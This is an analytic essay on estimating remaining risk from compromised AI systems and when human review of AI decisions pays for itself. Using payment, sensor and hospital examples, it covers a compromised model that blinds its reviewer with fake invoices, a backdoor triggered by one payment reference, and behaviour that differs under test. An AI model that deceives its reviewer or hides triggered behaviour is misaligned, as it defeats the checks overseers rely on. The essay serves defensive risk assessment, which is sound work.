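*L* = *p* × [*f* × *H* + (1 − *f*) × *h*]

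where

- *L* is the expected loss per year;
- *p* is the probability of a compromise during the year;
- *H* is the harm that the compromised system does if the safeguards fail;
- *f* is the probability that the safeguards fail, given a compromise;
- *h* is the average harm that the system does before working safeguards stop it.

If either of two safeguards could stop the system, *f* is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. The second safeguard's overall failure rate can be used instead only if the two fail independently. A firm that faces several kinds of compromise can calculate *L* for each and add the results.

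### A thief in the payment system

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a thief takes control of the firm's payment system and tries to send 20 false payments of $50,000, or $1 million in total. With no safeguards, the expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year.

The firm then has a reviewer approve every payment. She catches each false payment with a probability of 60%, and her first catch ends the incident because she has the bank freeze the account. If her checks are independent of each other, the first payment gets through 40% of the time, the first two 16% of the time, and so on. The average harm per incident is

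*h* = $50,000 × (0.4 + 0.4<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.4<sup>20</sup>) ≈ $33,333

and the expected loss falls to about $667 a year. All 20 payments would slip through about once in 91 million incidents. At one incident every 50 years, that would take about 4.5 billion years, roughly the age of the Earth. No payment desk is that reliable, so the assumption of independence must be wrong.

A thief who controls the system may also control what the reviewer sees. Suppose that 30% of compromises blind her, for example by showing her a convincing invoice for each false payment. All 20 payments then go through in 30% of incidents, and she works as before in the other 70%:

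*L* = 0.02 × [0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $33,333] ≈ $6,467.

A loss cap is a fixed limit on the harm a system can do before it is stopped. Suppose the firm's bank blocks payments to new accounts once they total $200,000, and lifts the block only after speaking to a director. With the cap and no reviewer, the expected loss is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000. With both the cap and a reviewer, it is about $1,655.

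| Safeguards | Expected loss per year | Worst loss in one incident | Chance of that loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | 2% |
| Reviewer, checks independent | $667 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 4.5 billion |
| Reviewer, blinded in 30% of compromises | $6,467 | $1,000,000 | 0.6% |
| Loss cap only | $4,000 | $200,000 | 2% |
| Loss cap and the same reviewer | $1,655 | $200,000 | 0.64% |

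The cap alone does better than the reviewer who can be blinded, even though it doesn't distinguish false payments from genuine ones. It will also delay some genuine payments.

These figures assume that the thief ignores the safeguards when planning the theft. A thief who knew about the reviewer could send a single payment of $1 million, which would give the reviewer only one chance to catch it. Even if she was never blinded, the expected loss would then be 0.02 × 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $8,000, or 12 times the $667 in the table. The firm should therefore estimate the harm from the thief's best plan against the safeguards it has. The cap is less vulnerable to this kind of planning because the thief can't get more than $200,000 past it, however the payments are divided.

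### When one event defeats several safeguards

A compromise that also keeps the reviewer from detecting it is a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of Norwegian teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that fault. Coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures or location. In the payment firm, the root cause might be a stolen password, and the coupling factor a single login that opens both the payment system and the reviewer's screen.

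The most common way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, either of which can shut it down. Each fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per year, and technicians test both every τ years. The chance that neither works when needed is approximately

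[(1 − β)λτ]<sup>2</sup> / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The first term covers separate failures of the two sensors and the second covers shared ones. If each sensor fails once in 100 years on average and technicians test them yearly, a single sensor has a 0.5% chance of not working when needed. With two fully independent sensors, the chance that neither works is 0.0033%, which is 150 times lower. With a beta factor of 10%, that chance is 0.053%, which is between nine and ten times lower than with a single sensor. Shared failures then account for about 95% of the remaining risk. A third sensor of the same kind would barely help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables them all.

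The 30% in the payment example works like a beta factor because it is the share of compromises that also disable the reviewer. The next table shows the expected loss per year, without a cap, for different values of this share and her detection rate.

| Reviewer's detection rate | Never blinded | Blinded in 10% of compromises | Blinded in 30% of compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2,331 | $4,098 | $7,632 |
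| 60% | $667 | $2,600 | $6,467 |
| 90% | $111 | $2,100 | $6,078 |

If 30% of compromises blind the reviewer, raising her detection rate from 60% to 90% saves $389 a year. Even if she caught everything she could see, the expected loss would still be $6,000. Cutting the share of compromises that blind her from 30% to 10%, with her detection rate still at 60%, saves $3,867. The firm would therefore gain more by giving her a list of payments directly from the bank than by training her to read the system's screen more carefully.

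The right beta factor is hard to know, and engineers often take it from a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. It has 37 questions about matters such as separation and training, and it gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. They also report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Another checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives 30% for a design with the worst rating on every point.

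These values are probably too low for a compromised system, because they were meant for equipment that fails by accident, while an attacker looks for the one password or supplier that gives access to everything.

A firm might instead have a second AI system, from another supplier, check the first. Software engineers have tested a similar idea, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

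Programs with different designs don't fail independently, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. They still think that combining different designs makes a system more reliable, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

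Testing can't easily show whether two safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, give the example of programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, testers could run the programs for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure, yet an estimate that assumed independence would be about 1,000 times too low.

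The loss cap and the reviewer can also fail from the same cause. Suppose the cap fails in 5% of compromises. If these failures are independent of whether the reviewer is blinded, the expected loss with both safeguards is about $1,895. If the cap fails only in compromises that also blind her, perhaps because the thief has a director's login at the bank, the expected loss rises to about $2,455, and the yearly chance of losing the full $1 million more than triples, from 0.03% to 0.1%.

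### What a clean record proves

The longer a firm has gone without a compromise, the better its record supports an estimate below 2% a year. As with an audit that finds no bad cases, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have had more than 30 patients.

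If a payment system handles 1,000 test payments without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that makes 100,000 payments a year would send 300 to the wrong place.

For the yearly probability of compromise, each year is only one trial. Five years are too few for the shortcut, but solving (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> = 0.05 for the yearly probability *p* gives

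1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 45%.

Five clean years are therefore compatible with a yearly probability of 2% or 40%. The firm would need about 148 clean years to bring the upper limit down to 2%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

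When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since reported more than 220 million driverless miles, so a large fleet can gather evidence on this scale. A firm with one payment system can't gather evidence as quickly. It could pool its record with those of other firms, and 150 firms with a clean year each would bring the upper limit down to 2%. But the firms would have to be similar, and if they all used the same model, one malicious update could compromise all of them. Their 150 clean years would then be much weaker evidence than 150 independent trials.

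Even without an attacker, updates make the risk harder to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. A supplier that replaces its AI model every few months may never keep one in use long enough to gain that confidence.

A clean record also shows only that nobody noticed a compromise. If the firm detects half of all compromises, five years without a detection are consistent with a yearly probability of compromise of up to about 90%.

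The upper limit is not a best estimate, however. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no view about how often a system fails, they find that the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a clean period *t*<sub>0</sub> is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>).

After five clean years, this gives even odds of another five and a chance of about 17% that the system fails within the next year. That may still be too high for a firm that has good reasons to trust its system. If its experts start with an estimate of 2% and give it as much weight as 50 years of data, five clean years would lower the estimate only to about 1.8%, while one compromise in that time would raise it to about 3.6%.

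Most of the confidence in a low estimate therefore has to come from something other than the record, such as knowing who can change the system. In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, essentially has to believe that before testing begins.

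For the most demanding uses, no practical amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli consider a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A requirement this strict can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

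The firm should use its best estimate to calculate the expected loss and report the upper limit separately. Using the upper limit of 45% instead of 2% as a precaution would give an expected loss of $450,000 a year for the unprotected payment system, and the firm might then spend far too much on protecting it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this kind of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty.

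### Behaviour that tests do not trigger

Like an audit, the rule of three is reassuring only if later cases resemble the ones tested. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that test cases for software in general must be statistically representative of real use, and that a program that is reliable in one setting may be unreliable in another.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the payment model that redirects any payment with a particular eight-character reference. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possible references, so a million tests with random references would have about a one in 2.8 million chance of including the right one. The firm would almost certainly see no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.0003% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for payments with random references, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately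 uses the reference that triggers the backdoor.

Running more tests of the same kind barely changes this. The firm would need almost two trillion tests to have an even chance of finding the reference at random. The same problem applies to behaviour that depends on the date, the size of a payment or whether the system appears to be under test. A limit derived from testing applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled.

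Clean years have a similar weakness, because the number of attackers can change. A firm that moved $1 million a year for five years may have been too small to attract a skilled thief. If it now moves $1 billion a year, those five clean years are weak evidence that the sixth will be clean too.

A loss cap doesn't depend on predicting the trigger. Testers can try to push more than $200,000 past the bank's block, and the result applies whatever causes the payments. The firm still has to check that the payment system can't change the cap and that the cap actually stops payments, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which didn't stop that company's trading.

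### Where the numbers come from

Incident data is the most obvious source for the probability of compromise, but it is seldom in the right units. A firm whose AI agent does 1,000 runs a year might estimate a yearly probability of about 2% from Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test runs. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 6%. The larger problem is that the incidents happened in misconfigured tests of hacking ability, so the rate for an agent that pays invoices could be far lower or, if criminals target it, far higher.

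Incidents can be more useful for estimating how long a compromise lasts. OpenAI, for example, took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. A firm that checks its agents' records only occasionally shouldn't assume it would stop a theft within an hour.

When data is missing, firms have to ask experts. A common approach is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to more common risks. It recommends treating their estimates as starting beliefs and updating them with new evidence, such as model evaluation results. It also describes Bayesian networks, which map how one event changes the probability of others. Such a network could include the single login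 that exposes both the payment system and the reviewer's screen.

The third source is an adversarial test, in which people the firm trusts try to break in or get false payments approved. This is the best way to estimate how often safeguards fail together, because the testers can look for a shared weakness. Suppose they simulate ten compromises and blind the reviewer in three. The estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the expected loss with a reviewer between about $2,000 and $13,000. A thief may also be more skilled than the testers, so the expected loss could be higher still.

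Adversarial tests can also show that a detection rate is too optimistic. If the payment reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the expected loss would be about $10,200 instead of $6,467. Approving commands differs from checking payments, but the result gives the firm a reason to measure its own reviewer.

### Ranges and the worst case

None of these sources gives a precise answer, so each input should be a range. Suppose the firm thinks that the yearly probability of compromise is between 0.5% and 5%, and that between 10% and 60% of compromises would blind the reviewer. The table shows the expected yearly loss with both inputs at their lowest and with both at their highest.

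| Safeguards | Both inputs low | Both inputs high |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Reviewer only | $650 | $30,667 |
| Loss cap only | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $246 | $6,650 |

The range for the reviewer alone is so wide that a single figure would be misleading, but the table can still help the firm choose between safeguards. Having both leaves the smallest loss at either end of the range, before counting what they cost. If the firm can have only one, the reviewer is better when fewer than about 17% of compromises blind her, and the cap is better otherwise. This threshold doesn't depend on the yearly probability of compromise, because changing that probability multiplies both losses by the same factor. The firm can therefore choose between the two without knowing this probability, which is the hardest number to estimate, though it does need it to decide whether either safeguard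 is worth paying for.

The average annual loss also doesn't show how large or frequent individual losses are. With a reviewer alone, the average is $6,467, but the firm loses nothing in nearly every year and has about a 6% chance of losing the full $1 million at least once in ten years. If it has only $500,000 in reserve, that loss would bankrupt it. With the cap alone, the firm has about an 18% chance of losing $200,000 at least once in ten years, but it would survive.

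An estimate of the remaining risk should include the worst plausible loss and its probability alongside the average loss. This matters even more in a hospital or an armed force, where an average over many years would be little comfort after one incident that killed a hundred people.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build similar estimates for AI risks to society. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing the path to a harm into measurable steps and asking experts how an AI model's test results change the chance of success at each step. This can show which step most limits attackers, and so which ability is most worth testing. The paper acknowledges that early risk models depend heavily on experts because many AI risks have no precedent. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses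 expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also borrows from the nuclear and aerospace industries. It criticises current practice for testing selectively and leaving assumptions undocumented. Under its framework, assessors search for possible harms, assign each a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They then combine the results in a "risk report card". Bands are less precise than the figures in the payment example, but they may better reflect what assessors know when nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

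The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates the yearly worldwide harm from specific kinds of cyber-attack that use AI. It divides an attack into up to 14 parts, based on a standard list of hackers' tactics, and produces a range for the average harm.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Each model follows a single attack path, although real attackers can switch to another when one fails. The method also estimates uncertainty about the average, not the likelihood and size of extreme events, which experts find hard to judge intuitively. This gap is serious because most of the expected loss in the payment example came from the rare incidents in which everything got through.

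Long chains of estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If an attack has 14 steps and experts give each a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 23% chance of succeeding. If they give each step 80%, the chance falls to about 4%. Few experts could reliably tell a 90% chance from an 80% chance. Multiplying the estimates is also valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. This matters because an attacker skilled enough to complete the first ten steps is probably good at the rest.

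Human experts estimated how much AI helps the attacker in only one of the paper's models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the others, language models simulated the expert panel, because suitable people were scarce and the process is demanding. If the simulated experts all run on the same language model, they are likely to share its mistakes. Agreement among ten of them would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people, just as two copies of a payment model can't check each other.

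Another objection is that the test results used in these risk models don't measure real-world risk well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites a paper on cyber evaluations of language models with the words "don't capture real-world risk" in its title. A language model that can solve a hacking exercise may still fail against a company whose staff notice and respond, or it may do better than the exercise suggests if a skilled criminal is guiding it.

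Some of these estimates could be tested against events. If a model gave each of 500 firms a 2% yearly chance of compromise, and firms detected and reported their compromises, about ten should report one within a year. Forty reports would show that the estimate was far too low. But one year of reports would be almost no help in testing an estimate that a disaster occurs once in 1,000 years.

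## When is a human safeguard worth its cost?

In the payment example, a reviewer who checks every payment cuts the expected loss from theft by $13,533 a year. To decide whether to employ her, the firm also has to count what her work costs and the ordinary errors she catches, which are far more common than thefts.

### What review costs

Wages are the easiest cost to measure. By default, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) doubles a worker's pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). A reviewer earning the median American wage of $24.43 an hour therefore costs $48.86 an hour. At that rate, $1.50 pays for about 110 seconds of review and $20 pays for about 25 minutes, or eight minutes if a lawyer does it.

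Real reviews vary widely in length. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the software had tagged as normal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state that timed second checks in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes to do a broader check. At the median wage, the checks cost about $4 and $6 per case.

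Review can use up much of the time that AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-examines GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI said leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert reviewed each of GPT-5's outputs and redid the failures, the work was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if the model had made no mistakes, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

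Delay is the second cost, and it grows as a firm tries to save on wages. If cases arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of her day that the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, a case waits two minutes on average if she is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 98 minutes at 98%. The harm from a wait has no standard price, because it depends on what is waiting. HHS values an hour of a person's unpaid time at $20.27, which may be fair for a customer chasing a late refund but means nothing for a patient with a bleed in the brain.

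The third cost comes from good decisions that the reviewer wrongly stops. In the payment example, each one costs $30, enough to pay for about 37 minutes of staff time to sort out the problem.

Finally, a human safeguard can create false confidence, which may lead a firm to drop other safeguards. The payment firm, for example, would lose more to theft on average if it replaced its loss cap with a reviewer. Lijo tested a related effect on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When it was told that the drafts had errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may react differently, but they also have less reason to check when they believe errors are rare.

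### The rule for one decision

A reviewer is worth her cost when

A human safeguard is worth its cost when the losses it prevents exceed the costs it adds. It prevents losses from errors (error rate × detection rate × loss per error) and from a compromised system. It adds the cost of review and the cost of wrongly stopping good decisions (share of good decisions × false alarm rate × cost of a wrong stop).

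Every amount is an average per decision, and the review cost includes any harm from waiting. Suppose the payment firm makes 100,000 payments a year, of which 0.5% are wrong at a cost of $400 each. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong payments and stops 1% of the good ones. The left side is

0.005 × 0.6 × $400 + $0.135 ≈ $1.34

and the right side is

$1.50 + 0.995 × 0.01 × $30 ≈ $1.80.

The firm loses about 46 cents on each payment she reviews.

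*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Review has the lower expected loss when the chance that the software is right is below

1 − *r* − *c* / *L*,

where *r* is the chance that the figure is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. In the payment example, *r* is 0.2%, so a $400 error is worth reviewing for only if the system is less than about 99.4% sure. For a $4,000 error, the threshold is about 99.8%. A firm that sends every payment below 99% to a reviewer, whatever its size, will therefore check some payments needlessly and miss others that deserve a check. The paper adds that a fuller model may need to include queueing delay and errors that reviewers introduce.

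Lijo's model also lets the reviewer choose how long to look. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but costs 600 minutes of work when it gets through, checking pays only while the AI's error rate is above

5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

Until an AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate. A reviewer who knows how often the AI errs spends less time checking a better one, so the same share of errors gets through. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it fails under some alternatives. In the model, trusting an AI too much is also a worse mistake than trusting it too little. Believing that it errs ten times less often than it does can lead to a loss of about 34 minutes per task, compared with about seven for believing that it errs ten times more often.

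### The payment firm's accounts

Over a year, the firm makes 500 wrong payments. A reviewer who checks everything catches 300 of them and saves $120,000, but her reviews cost $150,000 and she wrongly stops 995 good payments. With selective review, she checks only the riskiest 10% of payments. If these contain 70% of the errors, or 350, she catches 210 of them.

| Arrangement | Saved on errors | Saved on compromise | Cost of reviews | Cost of wrong stops | Net gain |
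|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $120,000 | $13,533 | $150,000 | $29,850 | −$46,317 |
| Review the riskiest 10% | $84,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $2,895 | $66,105 |
| Loss cap only | $0 | $16,000 | $0 | Not counted | $16,000 |
| Review everything, with cap | $120,000 | $18,345 | $150,000 | $29,850 | −$41,505 |
| Review the riskiest 10%, with cap | $84,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $2,895 | $82,105 |

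The table assumes that selective review catches no compromised payments, because a thief who controls the system can make false payments look routine. The cap still works against such a thief, so it adds $16,000 to the gain. It will also block some genuine payments, but at $30 each, it could block 533 a year before their cost exceeded the $16,000.

Full review loses money because of the 90,000 payments outside the riskiest 10%. Checking them catches 90 more errors, worth $36,000, but costs about $162,000 in reviews and wrongly stopped payments. Even after counting the $13,533 saved in losses from a compromised system, the firm is about $112,000 worse off than if it had reviewed only the riskiest 10%.

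The reviewer's value against a thief also depends on the firm's other safeguards. She saves the firm $13,533 a year in losses from compromise without a cap, but only $2,345 with one. A firm that adds up what each safeguard would save on its own will therefore overstate their combined savings.

### Which inputs would reverse the answer

The next table changes one input at a time, with no cap in place.

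| Input | Value used | Reviewing everything pays if it is | Reviewing the riskiest 10% loses money if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per error | $400 | Above $554 | Below $85 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | Above 0.69% | Below 0.11% |
| Detection rate | 60% | Above 83% | Below 13% |
| Cost per review | $1.50 | Below $1.04 | Above $8.11 |
| Cost of a wrong stop | $30 | No value is low enough | Above $715 |
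| Yearly chance of compromise | 2% | Above 8.8% | No effect |
| Share of errors in the riskiest 10% | 70% | No effect | Below 15% |

The case against full review would reverse if the average error cost $554 instead of $400, and a firm could easily misjudge that cost by more than the difference. The case for selective review is much stronger. It pays even if the ranking is only a little better than chance, since a random 10% of payments would contain 10% of the errors. If each review took five minutes and cost about $4, as in the SNAP income checks, selective review would still gain about $40,000 a year, while full review would lose about $303,000.

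*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found similar reversals with an environmental AI system that refers some cases to a reviewer. When a missed problem cost 5 units, reviewing cases cost slightly more than it saved. At 10 units, review cut the total cost by 19.2%, and at 100 by 78.4%. In one simulation, the system ignored the reviewer's accuracy when choosing which cases to refer. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

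The detection rate is therefore worth measuring. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-built software, recommends planting known faults among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the payment firm planted 100 faults and its reviewer caught 60, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. That range is well above 13% and well below 83%, so the test would support selective review and count against full review, at a cost of $150 in review time. The planted faults have to be as hard to spot as real ones, though.

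The loss per error may also depend on the number of errors. From October 2027, US states must pay a share of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Preventing a few errors could therefore save a state at 6.1% much more than a state at 4%.

### When errors kill people

Suppose a hospital network pays reviewers $20 to check each of a million AI decisions. Ten of the decisions contain a fatal error, and the reviewers catch half of them. The network spends $20 million to prevent five deaths, or $4 million per death.

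American regulators would normally consider that good value. HHS uses a central figure of $14.1 million for preventing a death in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and the U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives a much lower British figure of £2,411,659 for a road death (in 2023 prices, despite the title), or about $3.1 million at $1.30 to the pound. The same review would therefore be too expensive by the British standard.

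The average of $4 million per death prevented also doesn't show how unevenly the benefit is spread. If the riskiest 10% of decisions contain seven of the ten fatal errors, reviewing them costs $2 million and prevents 3.5 deaths on average, at about $571,000 each. Reviewing the other 90% costs $18 million and prevents 1.5 deaths, at $12 million each. The American figures would still narrowly justify reviewing everything.

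The 50% detection rate may be too high for errors this rare. At 25 minutes per review, a full-time reviewer would encounter a fatal error about once every 20 years. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the cost would be about $14.7 million per death averted, slightly more than either American figure.

Reviewers can also cause deaths by overriding correct decisions. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a million reviews produce about 10,000 wrong overrides. If three of those are fatal, review prevents two deaths overall, at $10 million each. If six are fatal, the network spends $20 million and one more person dies than without review, so review isn't worth its cost however highly a life is valued.

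### Prices on lives and guessed probabilities

Regulators say the value they put on a life is a price for small changes in risk, which is their answer to the many people who object to pricing a life at all. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk that would prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one "statistical life". It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

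*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, argues that leaving this value out would treat human safety as worth nothing. It also says its figures are not intended for emergencies or rescues. A hospital could therefore use them to decide how many reviewers to employ, but a doctor shouldn't use them to decide whether to treat a particular patient.

An organisation can avoid part of the problem by comparing deaths averted per dollar. If spending the $20 million on more nurses would prevent ten deaths and spending it on review would prevent five, the nurses are the better choice whatever dollar value the organisation places on a life. This comparison does not determine how much to spend in total. It also does not account for fairness, which matters because the patients who die from wrong overrides are not the ones whom review saves.

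People who accept putting a price on preventing a death still disagree about the amount. In February 2026 the US consumer-safety regulator withdrew guidance that valued preventing a child's death at twice the adult figure, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

A second objection is that many of the probabilities are guesses, so the result looks more exact than it is. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like −$46,317, but the firm can still calculate how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. Full review is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of compromise is above 8.8%, so the firm doesn't need to know whether that chance is 1% or 4%. If its estimates ranged from 5% to 15%, the calculation couldn't settle the decision, and the firm would do better to test its security or choose a safeguard that works across the whole range.

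Leaving out an uncertain harm is also a guess, because it gives the harm a weight of zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA cited uncertainty when it stopped putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. Its analysis for repealing a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions put a dollar value on the cost savings but on none of the health effects, according to The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Court challenges to the repeal were pending in June. Critics argue in Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026) that the agency's earlier methods already allowed for the uncertainty. A range would have been more informative than no estimate, and this is also true for a firm that can't say exactly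 how likely a theft is.

### Reviewers against other safeguards

Review may pay for itself and still be a worse choice than something cheaper.

| Safeguard | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Decisions are few and costly, and she has information the system lacks | Expensive, slow and likely to miss rare errors |
| Loss cap | Losses can build up quickly | Doesn't stop small errors, and blocks some genuine decisions |
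| Delay before an irreversible step | Someone will notice the problem before the delay ends | Does harm when the decision is urgent |
| Second independent system | There are too many decisions for people to check | May share the first system's blind spots |
| Automatic cross-check | Another record contains the right answer | Can't find what no record contains |
| Audit | The organisation can undo errors, or doesn't know how common they are | Comes too late to prevent the errors it finds |

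A cross-check can be worth its cost even if it is much less accurate than a person. Suppose software compares each payment with the supplier's last invoice, at two cents per payment, and wrongly stops 1% of good payments, the same rate as the human reviewer. It would cost $31,850 a year, including the cost of the wrong stops, so it would save money if it caught more than 16% of errors, whereas a person reviewing every payment has to catch 83%.

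A system can also combine cross-checks with human review. Chohlas-Wood simulated one in which AI flags possible mistakes in SNAP cases and a person checks each flag, starting with the riskiest cases. Using risk scores alone to choose cases for review cost about seven times as much. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right, although its effectiveness is largely unproven. It also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and checking one part of a case without a flag takes ten. The AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, so some errors would still need another kind of check.

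How easily an organisation can undo its decisions may matter more than how often they are wrong. If the payment firm could recover four-fifths of the money it sends to the wrong place, an error would cost $80 instead of $400. That is below the $85 at which selective review breaks even, so the firm would do better to drop the reviewer, audit a sample and ask for the money back. Delaying an irreversible step can help, but only if someone discovers the problem before the delay ends. A 24-hour hold on payments would stop a theft that the firm notices the same evening, but a delay that short would not have helped with a breach like that of the Medicare portal, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find.

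Human review is expensive when there are many small decisions, because its cost rises with every case. A cap costs about the same to set up for a million payments as for a thousand. Review is cheap when there are only a few large decisions. A firm that makes 50 transfers of $1 million a year could spend $50 checking each one, or $2,500 in total. If 0.5% of the transfers would otherwise be lost and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the checks save an average of $150,000 a year.

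Some decisions must be made faster than a competent reviewer can check them, and for these *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends preset limits. Knight Capital was in that position, but the planners of the Minab strike could have waited for a check. Half an hour of review for each of the campaign's first 1,000 targets would have cost about $75,000, even at the $149 an hour that Kearsley gives for a lawyer.

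## Should some decisions stay with people even where a machine is more accurate?

An organisation that counts only costs and prevented losses will remove a reviewer once she costs more than she saves. Many people think that some decisions should stay with humans anyway, but where a machine is more accurate, this means more mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly jails five defendants in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly jail two. Keeping the judge then sends three more people in every 1,000 to jail by mistake. Anyone who defends this on principle has to explain why those extra mistakes are worth accepting, or what the comparison leaves out.

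### Dignity

On one view, a process that can't grasp what it is doing should never kill or condemn a person. Sharkey (2019), a professor of AI and robotics, objects to giving life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". AI systems have become much more capable, but that may not answer the objection. A soldier may hold fire because he understands that the man in his sights has a life to lose, whereas a machine may do so without that understanding, only because it has classified the man differently.

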